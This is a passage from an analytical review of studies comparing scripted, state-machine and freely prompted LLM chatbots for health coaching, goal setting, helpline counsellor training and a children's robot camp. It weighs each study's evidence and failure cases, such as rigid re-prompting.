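A developer can also give a model an expert's script and rely on the model to follow it. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that encourage physical activity. Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote 1,876 lines of dialogue on 26 topics, arranged as trees with branches for different answers. The scripts used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts.

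In the first study, 43 people tried four chatbots in varying order:

- A scripted bot sent only the experts' lines.
- A freely prompted GPT-4o received the topic and its definition, but no script.
- A fine-tuned GPT-4o received the same short prompt after further training on the experts' dialogues.
- A fourth version, also GPT-4o, had every branch of the script for the current topic in its prompt.

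The fourth version's prompt contained the whole procedure for a single topic. According to the method description, the model received a limited set of valid next steps at each turn, but the published prompt contains all the branches and instructs the model to work out where it is among them. It also instructs the model to stay strictly within the script, but to "intelligently adapt" when nothing in the script matches the user's message.

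Both kinds of alignment are weaker than enforcement by code, since neither stops the model from skipping a question or taking the wrong branch.

| | Scripted bot | Freely prompted | Fine-tuned | Script in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions asked | 98.8% | 12.6% | 70.2% | 96.4% |
| Topics brought to a natural end | 100% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| Language quality (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 3.95 |
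| Relevance | 3.26 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| Empathy | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 |
| Engagement | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.90 |
| Resemblance to motivational interviewing | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74 |
| Motivation to change | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

The model with the script in its prompt followed the script almost as closely as the scripted bot did and had the highest average rating on all eight scales. It scored significantly higher than the scripted bot on five of them, including language quality and empathy, but significantly higher than the freely prompted model only on relevance and resemblance to motivational interviewing. The fine-tuned model significantly outperformed the scripted bot only on empathy, as did the freely prompted model, although the paper's abstract describes aligned models in general as broadly superior.

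The freely prompted model's 12.6% does not establish that it counselled people badly, because it had not been shown the questions and could ask one only by coming up with something similar itself. People thought it resembled motivational interviewing exactly as much as the scripted bot, which asked nearly all the questions. Apparently, asking the right questions was not enough without replies that fitted people's answers.

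The fine-tuned model missed almost a third of the questions and finished fewer topics than the model that had never seen the script. The small models trained on travel and insurance flowcharts did much better, perhaps because they learned from thousands of complete conversations. Sun and colleagues had fewer than 2,000 lines to train on, and users could ask questions that the experts had not anticipated.

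One participant liked that the chatbot with the script in its prompt answered specific questions and then returned to the earlier subject. The clinic's bot should handle the question about parking the same way, and here the model did so without any code to bring it back. But the session was planned to take 30 minutes, including all four chatbots and their questionnaires. That left about seven minutes per chatbot, too little for participants to find out whether its questions became repetitive.

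### Ten days with less of the script

The second study lasted ten days and had 21 participants. It tested a version that needed only the experts' questions and advice, which made up 704 lines, or 37.5% of the full script. At each turn, one model call chose whether to ask a question, reflect what the user had said, or give advice. A second call wrote the reply, paraphrasing the experts' lines for questions and advice but composing reflections freely.

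This is closer to a hybrid design, because each turn passes through a fixed two-step process in which the model chooses from a short list. In a preliminary test on annotated counselling sessions, a fine-tuned GPT-4o matched the human-labelled strategy 63.6% of the time on one dataset and 47.2% on another, where a reply could combine several strategies. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because more than one strategy often suits the moment. That is reasonable when the choice is between a reflection and a question, but the same accuracy would be poor for a transition check.

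Everyone used the scripted bot for five days. For the other five, one group used the language model with the full script in its prompt, and the other used it with the partial script. Each cell lists the scripted bot's rating first, then the language model's. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Rating | Full script in the prompt | Partial script |
|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 3.26 / 3.84* | 3.35 / 3.83 |
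| Empathy | 2.81 / 3.54* | 2.67 / 3.70* |
| Engagement | 2.69 / 3.18 | 2.74 / 3.23 |
| Resemblance to motivational interviewing | 3.38 / 3.83* | 3.59 / 3.90 |
| Bond with the chatbot | 3.28 / 3.87* | 3.56 / 3.83 |
| Usability | 3.50 / 4.04* | 3.56 / 4.09* |

The two language-model versions received similar ratings, with no significant differences. However, the study split just 21 people between two groups and could easily have missed a real difference, so it does not show that the partial script works equally well. The partial script may save experts a good deal of writing, but the researchers did not measure the experts' time.

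Motivation to exercise rose from 3.74 to between 4.07 and 4.14 with all three chatbots. Average daily steps increased with both language-model versions and fell until the fourth day with the scripted bot. In a group this small, though, a few unusually active people could have produced that pattern. The study had no freely prompted model, so it can't show whether any of these benefits required a script.

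### Preparing 802 people for a doctor's visit

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that also used prompts instead of code. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. The researchers, all at Google, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, in every version. The structured prompt took people through a series of steps: describing their situation, learning what to expect, getting general health information, and building a list of questions for the clinician. The control prompt told the model to answer health questions without giving medical advice. Both versions also kept a running summary of the conversation.

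| Outcome | Structured prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Wanted to use it again | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Left before finishing | 42.5% | 41.1% |

All the differences except the last were significant. The sequence of steps did not make noticeably more people leave, which is useful evidence because people who dislike a rigid conversation can close the app. But the satisfaction figures come from surveys completed after 460 of the 866 conversations, and frustrated users may have been less likely to respond.

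Tan and colleagues also tested standard and concise versions of the structured prompt and found similar results for both. This is some further reason to doubt that shorter messages explain the self-attachment result, although Tan and colleagues did not ask how natural the conversations felt.

Their control prompt contained no advice on how to prepare for a visit. The trial therefore compares guidance with almost no guidance, and the gain may come from the topics in the structured prompt rather than their order. The closest comparison in the self-attachment trial is between the whole-procedure prompt and the plain model, and there guidance did not raise satisfaction (3.35 with the prompt, 3.47 without). The results may differ because that trial was far smaller, but the tasks may matter too. Someone preparing for an appointment wants a finished list of questions, and each step brings it closer,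 while someone who wants to talk about a bad day may have no such goal.

Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A developer who relied only on patients' ratings could miss poor medical content, and one who relied only on clinicians' ratings could miss that patients did not feel helped.

### A robot assistant tested without operators

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) compares a state machine enforced by code with a single prompt. Both versions are spoken assistants that guide a factory operator who teaches a robot by moving objects from one area to another. In the state machine version, one model call identifies what the operator wants to do, code checks whether the current state permits it, and a second call writes the reply. The researchers tested both versions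 with six models of 3 to 20 billion parameters in five prepared scenarios, which included out-of-order commands and vague remarks such as "I'm done". One human reviewer scored 166 turns per model for correct actions and relevant messages. The state machine raised both scores, averaged over the scenarios, for every model. The gain in correct actions ranged from 1 percentage point for Qwen3 14B with step-by-step reasoning on to 30 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

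The single prompt did better in some individual scenarios. With an uncertain operator, Qwen3 14B chose the right action in 94% of turns with the single prompt and 81% with the state machine, a difference of only two of the scenario's 16 turns. The state machine also slowed replies by 2.5 to 6.3 seconds for most models, and by 39 and 45 seconds for the two slowest, on fairly modest hardware. Pauses that long would surely make a spoken conversation feel unnatural, but the evaluation could not measure this because no operators took part and nobody rated naturalness. Garcia and colleagues note that studies with operators are still needed.

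### Whether structure must feel unnatural

The experiments with people do not support the claim that structure must make a dialogue feel less natural. The strongest evidence against it is the self-attachment trial, although the memory may have contributed to that result. Scores on Sun and colleagues' language-quality scale, which includes naturalness and resemblance to a person, also did not fall when a prompt contained the full script.

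People in those studies liked the scripted bot least. It covered the same material as the version with the full script in its prompt, but it could not adapt its wording or answer unexpected questions. Its language rating was lower in the ten-day study than in the single session, but the participants were different, so this is only weak evidence that fixed wording becomes more irritating with repeated use.

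Other users have found structured language-model systems artificial. Some participants in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) complained of a predetermined flow, and one called the chatbot "not human". In interviews for *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), participants remarked 29 times that an assistant for planning routines sounded natural and 14 times that it pursued its goal too narrowly. People can evidently find a system's wording natural and still dislike being held to its task, so a single rating of naturalness may miss that dislike.

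## Experiments with people: how much the model should do inside fixed steps

A developer who has settled on fixed steps must still decide what the language model does in each one. The model could offer examples, judge the user's answers, write every message, or do nothing. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* compared these options in a preregistered experiment in December 2024, in which researchers randomly assigned 543 UK adults to one of five chatbots.

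Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes using a phone app to set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and plan how to act on it. The design drew on two ideas from psychology. One is goal-setting theory, which holds that goals should be specific and difficult but attainable. The other is the implementation intention, an if-then plan that ties an action to a cue, such as "When I get home from work on Monday, I will go for a swim."

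| Version | What the user gets | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Two fixed messages that explain good goals and good plans | Nothing |
| Scripted guide | Prewritten questions about the type of goal, the goal itself, its difficulty, an action and a cue | Nothing |
| Guide with suggestions | The same script, with three examples that fit the user's own goal | Summarises the answers and writes the examples |
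| Guide with feedback | Follow-up questions until each answer is complete | Writes every message and judges when a step is complete |
| All features | Follow-up questions and tailored examples | Writes every message, judges each step and offers examples |

The scripted guide moves on after any answer, even if a user gives "this evening" as the cue for an action. The version with feedback asks the user for something more concrete.

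### How the model requests a transition

In the feedback version, the model can't change the state by itself. It has to request the change through a function call, a structured output that names a function and gives its inputs so that ordinary code can act on it. Each state has its own function.

In the state for making a goal specific, the prompt contains the user's goal and two requirements: a clear date and a measurable outcome. If the user's goal is to run five kilometres, both are missing, so the model asks about them one at a time. Once the user settles on running it in under 20 minutes by 1 December, the model calls `got_specific_goal` with that wording as input. The server verifies the call and moves the conversation to the next state. The storytelling system for children used a marker for the same purpose, but code can check a function call more easily because its format is fixed.

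The server can check only that the model called the right function and supplied a goal, because the published function has a single text field. The model still judges whether the goal is specific. All participants reached the final state, so no one got stuck in a loop of re-prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the mechanism was reliable, but participants would also have reached the end if the model had accepted vague answers, and the researchers did not count how often it did.

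The researchers used GPT-4o and set its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, close to zero. At higher settings, models sometimes strayed from the intended behaviour. At the time, the researchers considered GPT-4o the only model that could manage the transitions reliably, but they add that open models released in 2025 can too.

### What each feature added

Two people scored every goal and plan from 0 to 4, and their scores agreed closely. A goal earned up to two points for its timeframe and two for being measurable. A plan earned one point each for an if-then format, a suitable action, a time and a place. Participants rated the other outcomes themselves. Social presence is the sense of being in contact with a person.

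| Outcome | Form | Scripted guide | Guide with suggestions | Guide with feedback | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specificity (0–4) | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Plan quality (0–4) | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Social presence (1–7) | 3.76 | 3.81 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| Goal commitment (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Intention to act (slider) | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

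The scripted guide, which used no language model, significantly outperformed the form on both goals and plans. Adding feedback significantly improved both again, by about as much as the fixed steps had. Suggestions did not significantly improve either. The version with all features produced slightly more specific goals than feedback alone, but no better plans. The researchers advise treating the difference in goals (p = 0.044) with caution.

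Suggestions may even have made plans worse. The researchers tested only for improvement, so their test could not show a significant decline. The drop from 2.11 to 1.79 has a z-score of −2.28, which would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.02 before correction for multiple comparisons. Some people may have adopted an example without adapting it into a complete plan, but the experiment did not examine this.

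Feedback also made the results more uniform. The standard deviation of goal specificity was 1.27 with the form and 1.11 with the scripted guide, but 0.63 with feedback and 0.56 with all features. Some narrowing is inevitable when scores approach the top of a scale, but a developer who wants every user to leave with a usable goal would still value it. These figures describe consistency between people, and the experiment did not measure consistency between repeated runs.

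The scoring favoured the versions with feedback because the model's instructions and the scorers' criteria were nearly the same. Both required a specific date and a measurable outcome, and both used running 5 km in under 20 minutes as an example. The gain therefore shows that re-prompts got people to supply the items on a checklist, which is useful when the checklist is sound. It is weaker evidence that the goals were better in any other way. The theory also recommends difficult goals, but participants' own ratings of goal difficulty did not increase with any of the features.

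The plan scores also depended heavily on format. A plan without an if-then link scored 0 overall, even if it had a clear action and time, such as "I will run tomorrow at 6pm". The form's very low average of 0.85 may partly reflect sensible plans in the wrong format.

In the version with feedback, the model both judged whether an answer was complete and wrote all the messages, so comparing it with the scripted guide doesn't separate the two effects. Testing a version where the model only judged completeness and code sent a prewritten re-prompt would show whether the generated wording mattered. If it didn't, a developer could get most of the benefit while keeping full control over what users read.

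None of the five groups used a freely prompted model, so the experiment shows what a model adds to fixed steps, but not how the steps help or hurt compared with letting the model run the conversation. The self-attachment trial tried to make that comparison. The researchers chose a state machine because they expected a model to drift during conversations of more than 30 turns, but they did not test this. GPT-4o with the same checklist in a single prompt might have done as well, or worse.

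### Clearer goals, weaker intentions

Participants' ratings showed little sign that they resented a chatbot that repeatedly asked for missing details. Average attitude towards the chatbot ranged only from 3.67 with feedback to 3.88 with all features, on a five-point scale, and neither attitude nor enjoyment differed significantly between versions. The version with feedback also had the lowest average for ease of use, 3.84, but none of the pairwise differences in ease of use were significant. The sessions were short and the participants were paid, so they had less reason to become impatient than someone using such an app every week.

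Users could not reliably tell which kind of help they had received. People who got suggestions agreed about as strongly as people who got feedback that the chatbot answered questions and flagged missing details, even though the version with suggestions flagged nothing. They also gave significantly higher ratings than users of the form for how useful they expected the tool to be in reaching their goal. A developer who relied on such ratings might choose suggestions, the one feature that did not improve the goals or plans.

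Social presence was significantly higher with each of the three versions that used a language model than with the form, while the scripted guide scored about the same as the form. The only comparison planned for the main analysis was between the form and the version with all features; the others were exploratory.

Motivation moved in the opposite direction. Intention to act was highest with the form and lowest with all features, and this difference was significant in an exploratory test (p = 0.005). The steady decline across the versions in between is only descriptive. For goal commitment, the paper gives conflicting results for the same comparison. The main text reports a nonsignificant drop of 0.10 points from the form to the version with all features, while an appendix reports a significant drop of 0.24. The group averages differ by 0.26, which fits the appendix better.

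The researchers suggest that working out the details made people more aware of the effort involved, or that the more elaborate chatbots left them feeling less in control of their own goal. They add that lower commitment could be more realistic. Part of the decline in intention may also come from the question itself, because each person rated how likely they were to carry out their own planned action, and it is easier to intend to exercise more than to intend to run in the park at seven on Monday. Nobody checked later who had acted, so the experiment can't show whether a specific plan with a weaker intention is better than a vague one with a stronger intention.

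### A virtual child with beliefs and desires

Users of the goal-setting chatbots only had to answer questions. In a training system for volunteers at De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch children's helpline, the trainee asks the questions and the chatbot plays a child who is being bullied at school. The trainee is the one who should follow the prescribed steps, which are to build rapport, clarify the child's story, agree on a goal for the conversation, work towards it and then close. If the trainee skips ahead, the child may leave the conversation.

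*Lilobot* (Grundmann, Al Owayyed and colleagues, 2025) describes the original scripted form of the system, which uses a belief-desire-intention model instead of a state machine. The virtual child has 17 beliefs, such as that the trainee understands the problem, each with a strength from 0 to 1. It also has five desires, such as talking about the problem or ending the conversation. Rules raise or lower the beliefs after each message, and when certain beliefs cross their thresholds, a different desire becomes active. The active desire, called the intention, determines what the child does next.

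In one example, a trainee says hello and sympathises, which strengthens the child's beliefs that the trainee can be trusted and understands. When the trainee asks what the child wants, the active desire changes to getting the bullies out of school, and the child asks the trainee to call the school. The helpline does not make such calls, but the designers included the request to test how trainees handle it. The trainee refuses without offering an alternative, which weakens the child's beliefs that the trainee can help. The trainee has also rushed through the child's story, which weakens the belief that the trainee is interested. The desire to end the conversation becomes active, and the child says "Bye!"

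The active desire resembles a state because it limits what can happen next. But a state machine like the clinic's has a short table of permitted moves, while here the next move depends on what has accumulated over the conversation. The same refusal might end one conversation but do little damage in another where the trainee had listened for longer. Even if each belief could take only 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the 17 beliefs would have about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible combinations. A developer couldn't list these in a table, so the course of a conversation is harder to predict from the design, even though the rules are fixed.

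Trainees can still inspect how the design works. After the conversation above, the trainee sees that the child's belief in the trainee's ability to solve the problem fell by 0.2. Nine of 28 experienced counsellors who tried the scripted version said that seeing this kind of reasoning was insightful.

The counsellors' main complaint, mentioned by 22 of the 28, was that the system did not understand them. It often misread complex sentences and accepted only one meaning per message, so it could misread a message that both expressed sympathy and asked a question. Often the simulated child kept saying that it did not understand, or kept asking for a call to the school, until the counsellor ended the conversation. Counsellors' confidence in their own skills fell from 3.72 to 1.71 on a scale from −5 to 5 after they used the system, but did not change significantly after they read a text about the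 procedure. Grundmann and colleagues suggest that counsellors may have been judging their ability to counsel this chatbot, not real children.

### Adding a language model to the virtual child

To address these complaints, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, added the small open model Llama 3.2 and left the rules in charge of the beliefs and desires. The model does three jobs:

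- It matches the trainee's message to one of the meanings the rules recognise. Code first finds the most similar of more than 2,000 labelled examples and puts them in the prompt, and the model picks the best match or answers "unknown".
- Once the rules have updated the beliefs and selected a response, the model writes a version of it in the child's voice. Its prompt includes the trainee's message, the child's current goal and four prewritten replies to imitate.
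- If it finds no match, the model writes a reply without examples. This is called the bypass, because the message does not go through the rules. The scripted version would instead have sent a default line, such as "I want you to call my school".

The bypass makes the conversation more flexible but somewhat less controlled. If a trainee said something wise or careless that the rules did not recognise, the child would answer sensibly without becoming any more or less trusting.

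Al Owayyed and colleagues then had 37 people play the counsellor for 15 minutes with each version, in random order and with a different bullying scenario each time. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none were recruited from the helpline. The researchers slowed the scripted version to match the 15 to 25 seconds the language model needed for each reply. Participants rated both versions from −3 to 3. The last column gives the probability, according to a Bayesian analysis, that the true average is higher with the language model.

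| Rating | Scripted | With language model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.975 |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 | 0.905 |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 | 0.845 |
| Attitude | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.988 |
| Overall experience | −0.02 | 0.46 | 0.991 |

The evidence is strongest for attitude and overall experience, and 26 of the 37 participants preferred the version with the language model. The improvement in attitude is very likely real (probability 0.988), but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.27 points. The preregistered plan had specified conventional significance tests rather than such probabilities, and under those tests the differences in natural behaviour (p = 0.18) and engagement (p = 0.29) were not significant. Even with the language model, the average score for natural behaviour was barely above neutral.

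In the goal-setting experiment, attitudes did not differ significantly between the scripted and generated versions. A plausible reason is that the scripted guide moved on after any answer, so it had little chance of misinterpreting one. The scripted child, by contrast, had to recognise whatever a trainee chose to ask, and its failures were obvious. If this is right, a model adds most to fixed steps when the user can take the lead.

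Participants' written comments are consistent with this. Six people described emotional engagement with the language model and one with the script. Four complained of unnatural responses from the language model and seven from the script. Ten called the script slow and six called the language model slow, although the delays were the same, so a dull reply may make the wait feel longer. The counts are small, and the two people who first coded the comments agreed only moderately often. The master's thesis on which the paper is based, Denga's *Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors* (2025), adds that the language model let participants concentrate on applying the counselling strategy, while the script felt boring.

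Seven people complained about abrupt endings with the script, and three did with the language model. The child is supposed to leave if the trainee neglects the procedure, so some of these endings were intended. Others may have happened because the system misunderstood a message. The researchers did not separate the two or measure how often the system recognised messages correctly during these conversations. In a separate test with 12 prepared messages, the language model identified all 14 meanings and the original software identified 12. The researchers conclude that the hybrid kept control over the structure of the conversation. The rules did remain in place, but the experiment did not measure how closely the child's behaviour followed them.

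### What helpline experts want from the child

In *Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children’s Helpline Counsellors* (Al Owayyed, 2026), three experts from De Kindertelefoon and a Dutch suicide-prevention helpline each tried the version with the language model for 15 minutes. Five of their 78 messages triggered the bypass, and the rules handled the other 73 (about 94%).

The experts found the system useful and engaging, but sometimes frustrating or unnatural when the child was rigid or misunderstood them. They wanted to keep some of this frustration, because counsellors often find it difficult to win the trust of someone who resists, and a reluctant child lets trainees practise this. However, the experts considered the child's sudden departures too strict and suggested that the child first show signs of dissatisfaction, so that the trainee has a chance to recover.

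They then read one conversation with this system and one with a GPT-4o that was told to play the child but had no model of beliefs. GPT-4o's child was easier to follow and gave richer detail, but its long, elaborate replies could seem uncanny. It also opened up almost immediately, so the trainee didn't need to earn its trust. The hybrid's replies were shorter, which some experts found less natural, but its conversation had clear moments a trainee could learn from. The comparison is only suggestive, because it used a single conversation from each system and the hybrid ran on a far smaller model. A better prompt could also have told GPT-4o to be reluctant and brief.

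The experiment with the language model did not measure learning, so it does not show whether trainees learn more from the more believable child. Al Owayyed did measure learning in a separate trial with 346 people, and found that practising with a scripted virtual child improved it more than only watching an educational video. Adding feedback for the trainee improved it further.

The experts also found the hybrid repetitive when they returned to the same scenario. They agreed that rewording the same behaviour would teach trainees little, and that trainees need different obstacles, settings and reactions. In this design, the language model varies the wording, while the obstacles come from the rules and the child's starting beliefs. Developers could therefore make practice more varied by changing those beliefs, without giving the model more control.

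## A reflection chatbot at a robot-building camp, turn by turn

The goal-setting experiment had 543 participants, enough to estimate average effects, while Sharma and colleagues had nine. But they coded every message and published most of the model's instructions, so readers can often work out which part of the hybrid caused a particular failure.

The participants, aged 9 to 13 and mostly Black girls, were attending a two-week summer camp in the United States, where each built and programmed a robot to present on a "robot runway". On the sixth or seventh day, each child typed to a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot talked as if it were the child's robot and asked about the child's goals, plans and progress to encourage reflection on the work.

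The chatbot used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The researchers ran it on a server they controlled because they considered the children's conversations private. Larger commercial models had performed about the same in a preliminary test on invented answers modelled on those of earlier campers.

### From question to follow-up

The prewritten main questions follow a fixed order with a few branches. The chatbot starts with small talk, then asks about the child's goal, the plan for reaching it, the day's work and any changes of design. It ends with the child's feelings about the showcase and about being a creator of technology. A menu choice moves the conversation on at once, but an open answer goes through more steps:

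1. The model checks whether the answer is relevant and detailed enough, and returns YES or NO. Its prompt describes what to look for in answers to that question and gives five to ten worked examples. A further prompt catches answers that are really questions.
2. After a YES, code sends the next prewritten question.
3. After a NO, the conversation stays in the same state. The model receives the last ten turns and writes one follow-up question.
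4. The child's new answer goes through the same check. After three re-prompts, code moves on whatever the child has written.

One child wanted the robot to walk and talk, and planned to do this "by coding". The check returned NO, and the model generated a follow-up question about which coding skills or tools would make the robot walk and talk. A fixed question could not have included the child's own goal.

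The model wrote only 24 of the chatbot's 213 messages, or about 11%, though it also judged every open answer.

The limit of three re-prompts per question is high. The chatbot asked each child about seven open questions, so a child whose answers never passed the check would get about 28 requests for an open answer, 21 of them re-prompts.

### How often the check was wrong

Two researchers compared the check's decisions with their own judgment of each answer.

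| | Model sent a follow-up | Model sent none |
|---|---|---|
| Answer needed a follow-up | 23 | 12 |
| Answer did not need one | 1 | 55 |

Precision, the share of follow-ups that were warranted, was 23/24 (96%). Recall, the share of inadequate answers that received a follow-up, was 23/35 (66%). By this count, the check rarely gave a child an unwarranted follow-up, but it missed about a third of the inadequate answers.

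The four counts add up to 91, although the paper reports only 88 open answers. The 24 follow-ups match the total given elsewhere, so the three extra answers are probably among those without a follow-up. One possible explanation is that the researchers coded ten children's conversations but excluded one from the results because of a technical failure. The discrepancy does not affect precision, but if all three extra answers were misses, recall would be 23/32, or 72%.

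In one of the misses, the chatbot asked why a child felt a certain way, the child typed "because", and the conversation moved on. Another child gave vague, loosely related answers throughout and never got a follow-up question. Sharma and colleagues had instructed the model to accept single words, fragments and vague hints, which helps explain why the chatbot didn't ask for more. They acknowledge that they made the check too permissive.

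But the check was not always permissive. When a child answered "coding" to a question about what they had got done that day, it returned NO, although "coding" is also a single word and is more informative than "because". The worked examples, which the paper does not print, may have set a higher standard for that question, or the model may have been inconsistent. Someone who read only the instructions could not have predicted which short answers would pass.

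### What the follow-ups achieved

Nine of the 24 follow-ups drew out a fuller answer. When asked for specifics, the child who had answered "coding" wrote, "I coded my robot to move and say word problems." Another child, when asked about feeling like a technology creator, replied "the same", then "idk". The model suggested that the child felt unsure and asked for a specific reason. The child answered, "Because I don't know how to code", which a camp instructor would want to know.

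Of the other 15 follow-ups, the researchers judged that the chatbot had misread the context in four and the child's mood in 11. Most of those 11 came from one child's conversation, so they are poor evidence of how often the problem would occur with other children. The researchers assigned every unsuccessful follow-up to one of these two categories, which left no category for a sensible follow-up that failed because the child had nothing to add.

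Answers grew from an average of 2.59 words before a follow-up to 3.55 after it, an increase of 37%. The paper also reports an average growth factor of 1.75. This is higher than 1.37 because it averages the individual ratios, so one answer that grew from one word to ten counts as a tenfold increase. The standard deviation of the factor was 3.27, and some answers shrank, in one case from five words to two.

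Even the modest increase in words is hard to interpret. The check tends to select unusually short answers, so the next answer would often be longer by chance. Length is also a crude measure of reflection, since "leave me alone" has more words than the average answer before a follow-up.

A group that received no follow-ups would have helped to separate these effects. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 survey of 1,800 US adults that included such a group. A chatbot based on GPT-3 asked another randomly assigned group for more detail or relevance after nearly every open answer, at most once per question. Coders who did not know each person's group found that follow-ups made answers about political and economic issues more specific and better explained.

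The follow-ups were a small burden on respondents. The average interview took six minutes instead of three, and an extra 2–3% dropped out at the first question. Those who finished rated the survey worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, but by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Generated follow-ups can therefore improve answers, at least from paid adults who are asked only once. Barari and colleagues did not test whether generated follow-ups work better than a fixed "Can you tell me more?"

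### Answers about the robot's hair

At this camp, hair and lashes were part of designing a robot, and the materials included wigs. When the model asked one child what they had got done that day, the child answered "your hair and your lashes". The model replied, "That doesn't seem to be about what you worked on today", and asked again. Another child answered "the hair and face". The model partly accepted this but kept asking for details, eventually about the colour, until the child wrote only "idk".

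The state machine worked as designed here, since it is supposed to stay on a question after a NO. The check made the first error, probably because the researchers had not given it enough information. The model could learn what counted as work on a robot only from the description and examples for each question, which evidently did not make clear that hair counted. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a few examples were not enough to convey the setting, and suggest letting the model look up camp materials and past designs.

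The researchers could have foreseen answers about hair. *I am a Technology Creator* (Li, Solyst and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot camp that some of the same researchers ran in 2022. All the girls there gave their robots some of their own features, such as their hairstyles, clothes or interests. One added a ponytail with pink ribbons to match the one she was wearing.

The model's small size may have contributed to the problem. A larger model might have guessed that a child talking to a robot about "your hair" was describing the robot's design, but nobody tested one on these answers. The preliminary comparison could have revealed such a difference only if its invented answers included cases like this. Elsewhere, the model accepted some answers about appearance. One child planned to make the robot a "nonchalant monster" by putting fur on it, and another was replacing its braids with a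 short ponytail and a bead crown. This suggests that the problem came more from the material for the question about the day's work than from a general inability to recognise decoration as design.

The instructions for writing follow-ups made the error worse because they begin with the statement that the user is not properly supplying the requested information. When the check was wrong, the second call started from a false premise, and the model passed it on to the child. A request such as "Tell me more about the lashes" would have done little harm whether the check was right or wrong. Developers can reduce the harm from a faulty check by writing re-prompts without any claim that the user answered incorrectly.

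The error table lists only one false trigger, although the researchers classified four follow-ups as misreading the context. They may have thought that a follow-up was appropriate after a brief answer about hair, but that the chatbot gave the wrong one. If all four counted as false triggers, precision would fall from 96% to 83% (20/24).

Children may also take such an error personally. In *ELLA* (2026), a study of a language-learning robot that families used at home, children felt that the robot was refusing to interact with them when it failed to recognize their speech, and one concluded that "she doesn't want to talk to me". The camp's chatbot also gave the impression that only programming counted as real work on a robot, which contradicted what the camp was trying to teach.

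### "Leave me alone"

The chatbot asked another child for one thing related to the robot that they had done or thought about that day. The child wrote "leave me alone". The model replied that it was still there to help and asked for just one small thing about the child's day or the robot.

Sharma and colleagues describe this as a failure to interpret the child's emotional state. They suggest that focusing the check on whether answers were reflective diverted the model's attention from emotional cues. However, the model did what its instructions required. The check's instructions listed refusals among the answers to reject, so NO was the correct output. The follow-up instructions then prohibited the model from letting the user steer the conversation away under any circumstance.

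The main fault was in the state machine, which had no transition for a refusal. A child could leave a question only by satisfying the check or using up the re-prompts, and either way the next question followed. The worked examples probably didn't cause this, because the check classified the message correctly. A larger model might have been more tactful, but it would still have asked again if it followed the same instructions.

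The researchers propose having the model reason about the child's engagement before it decides whether to continue. This would help only if the state machine also let the model stop. The check could return a third value, REFUSED, which would lead to the next question or end the conversation. A "skip" button would be simpler. Elahimanesh and colleagues' therapy chatbot handles refusal in a limited way. Its first state asks for the user's name and preferred level of formality, and also ends if the user explicitly declines to give them.

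In the therapy test by Wasenmüller and colleagues, the model broke the script to say goodbye when simulated patients refused every exercise. The camp's code prevented the model from leaving the script. This made the system more predictable here, but it also meant that the designers' omission affected any child who refused.

The error table does not show this problem. Only one of the 24 follow-ups counted as a false trigger, so at least ten of the 11 that misread a child's mood counted as correct triggers. A developer who monitored only precision would have seen a score of 96% and missed that most of the follow-ups failed to get a fuller answer.

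The same child later called the conversation "boring" and said that "the robot kept asking the same thing repeatedly, just in a different sentence". Another child also complained of repetition, and a third said the chatbot had asked about 27 questions, which is close to the average of nearly 24 messages it sent per conversation. The model wrote fewer than three of those messages, so the number of questions was mainly due to the human-written script, while the repetition probably came from the re-prompts. One of the more talkative children, however, liked being asked about everything they had accomplished.

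### Do small scaffolds make the interaction predictable?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that small structural scaffolds, such as rule-based phases, "can produce predictable interaction patterns" while preserving the benefits of generated text. The study provides little evidence for either part of this claim because it had no comparison group and did not measure predictability.

The order of the main questions was predictable because code fixed it. Whether a person could predict how the chatbot would respond to a particular answer is an open question, and some of the published figures are relevant to it.

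| Per child | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Menu answers | 6.22 | 0.44 |
| Open answers | 9.77 | 2.77 |
| Generated follow-ups | 2.66 | 2.74 |

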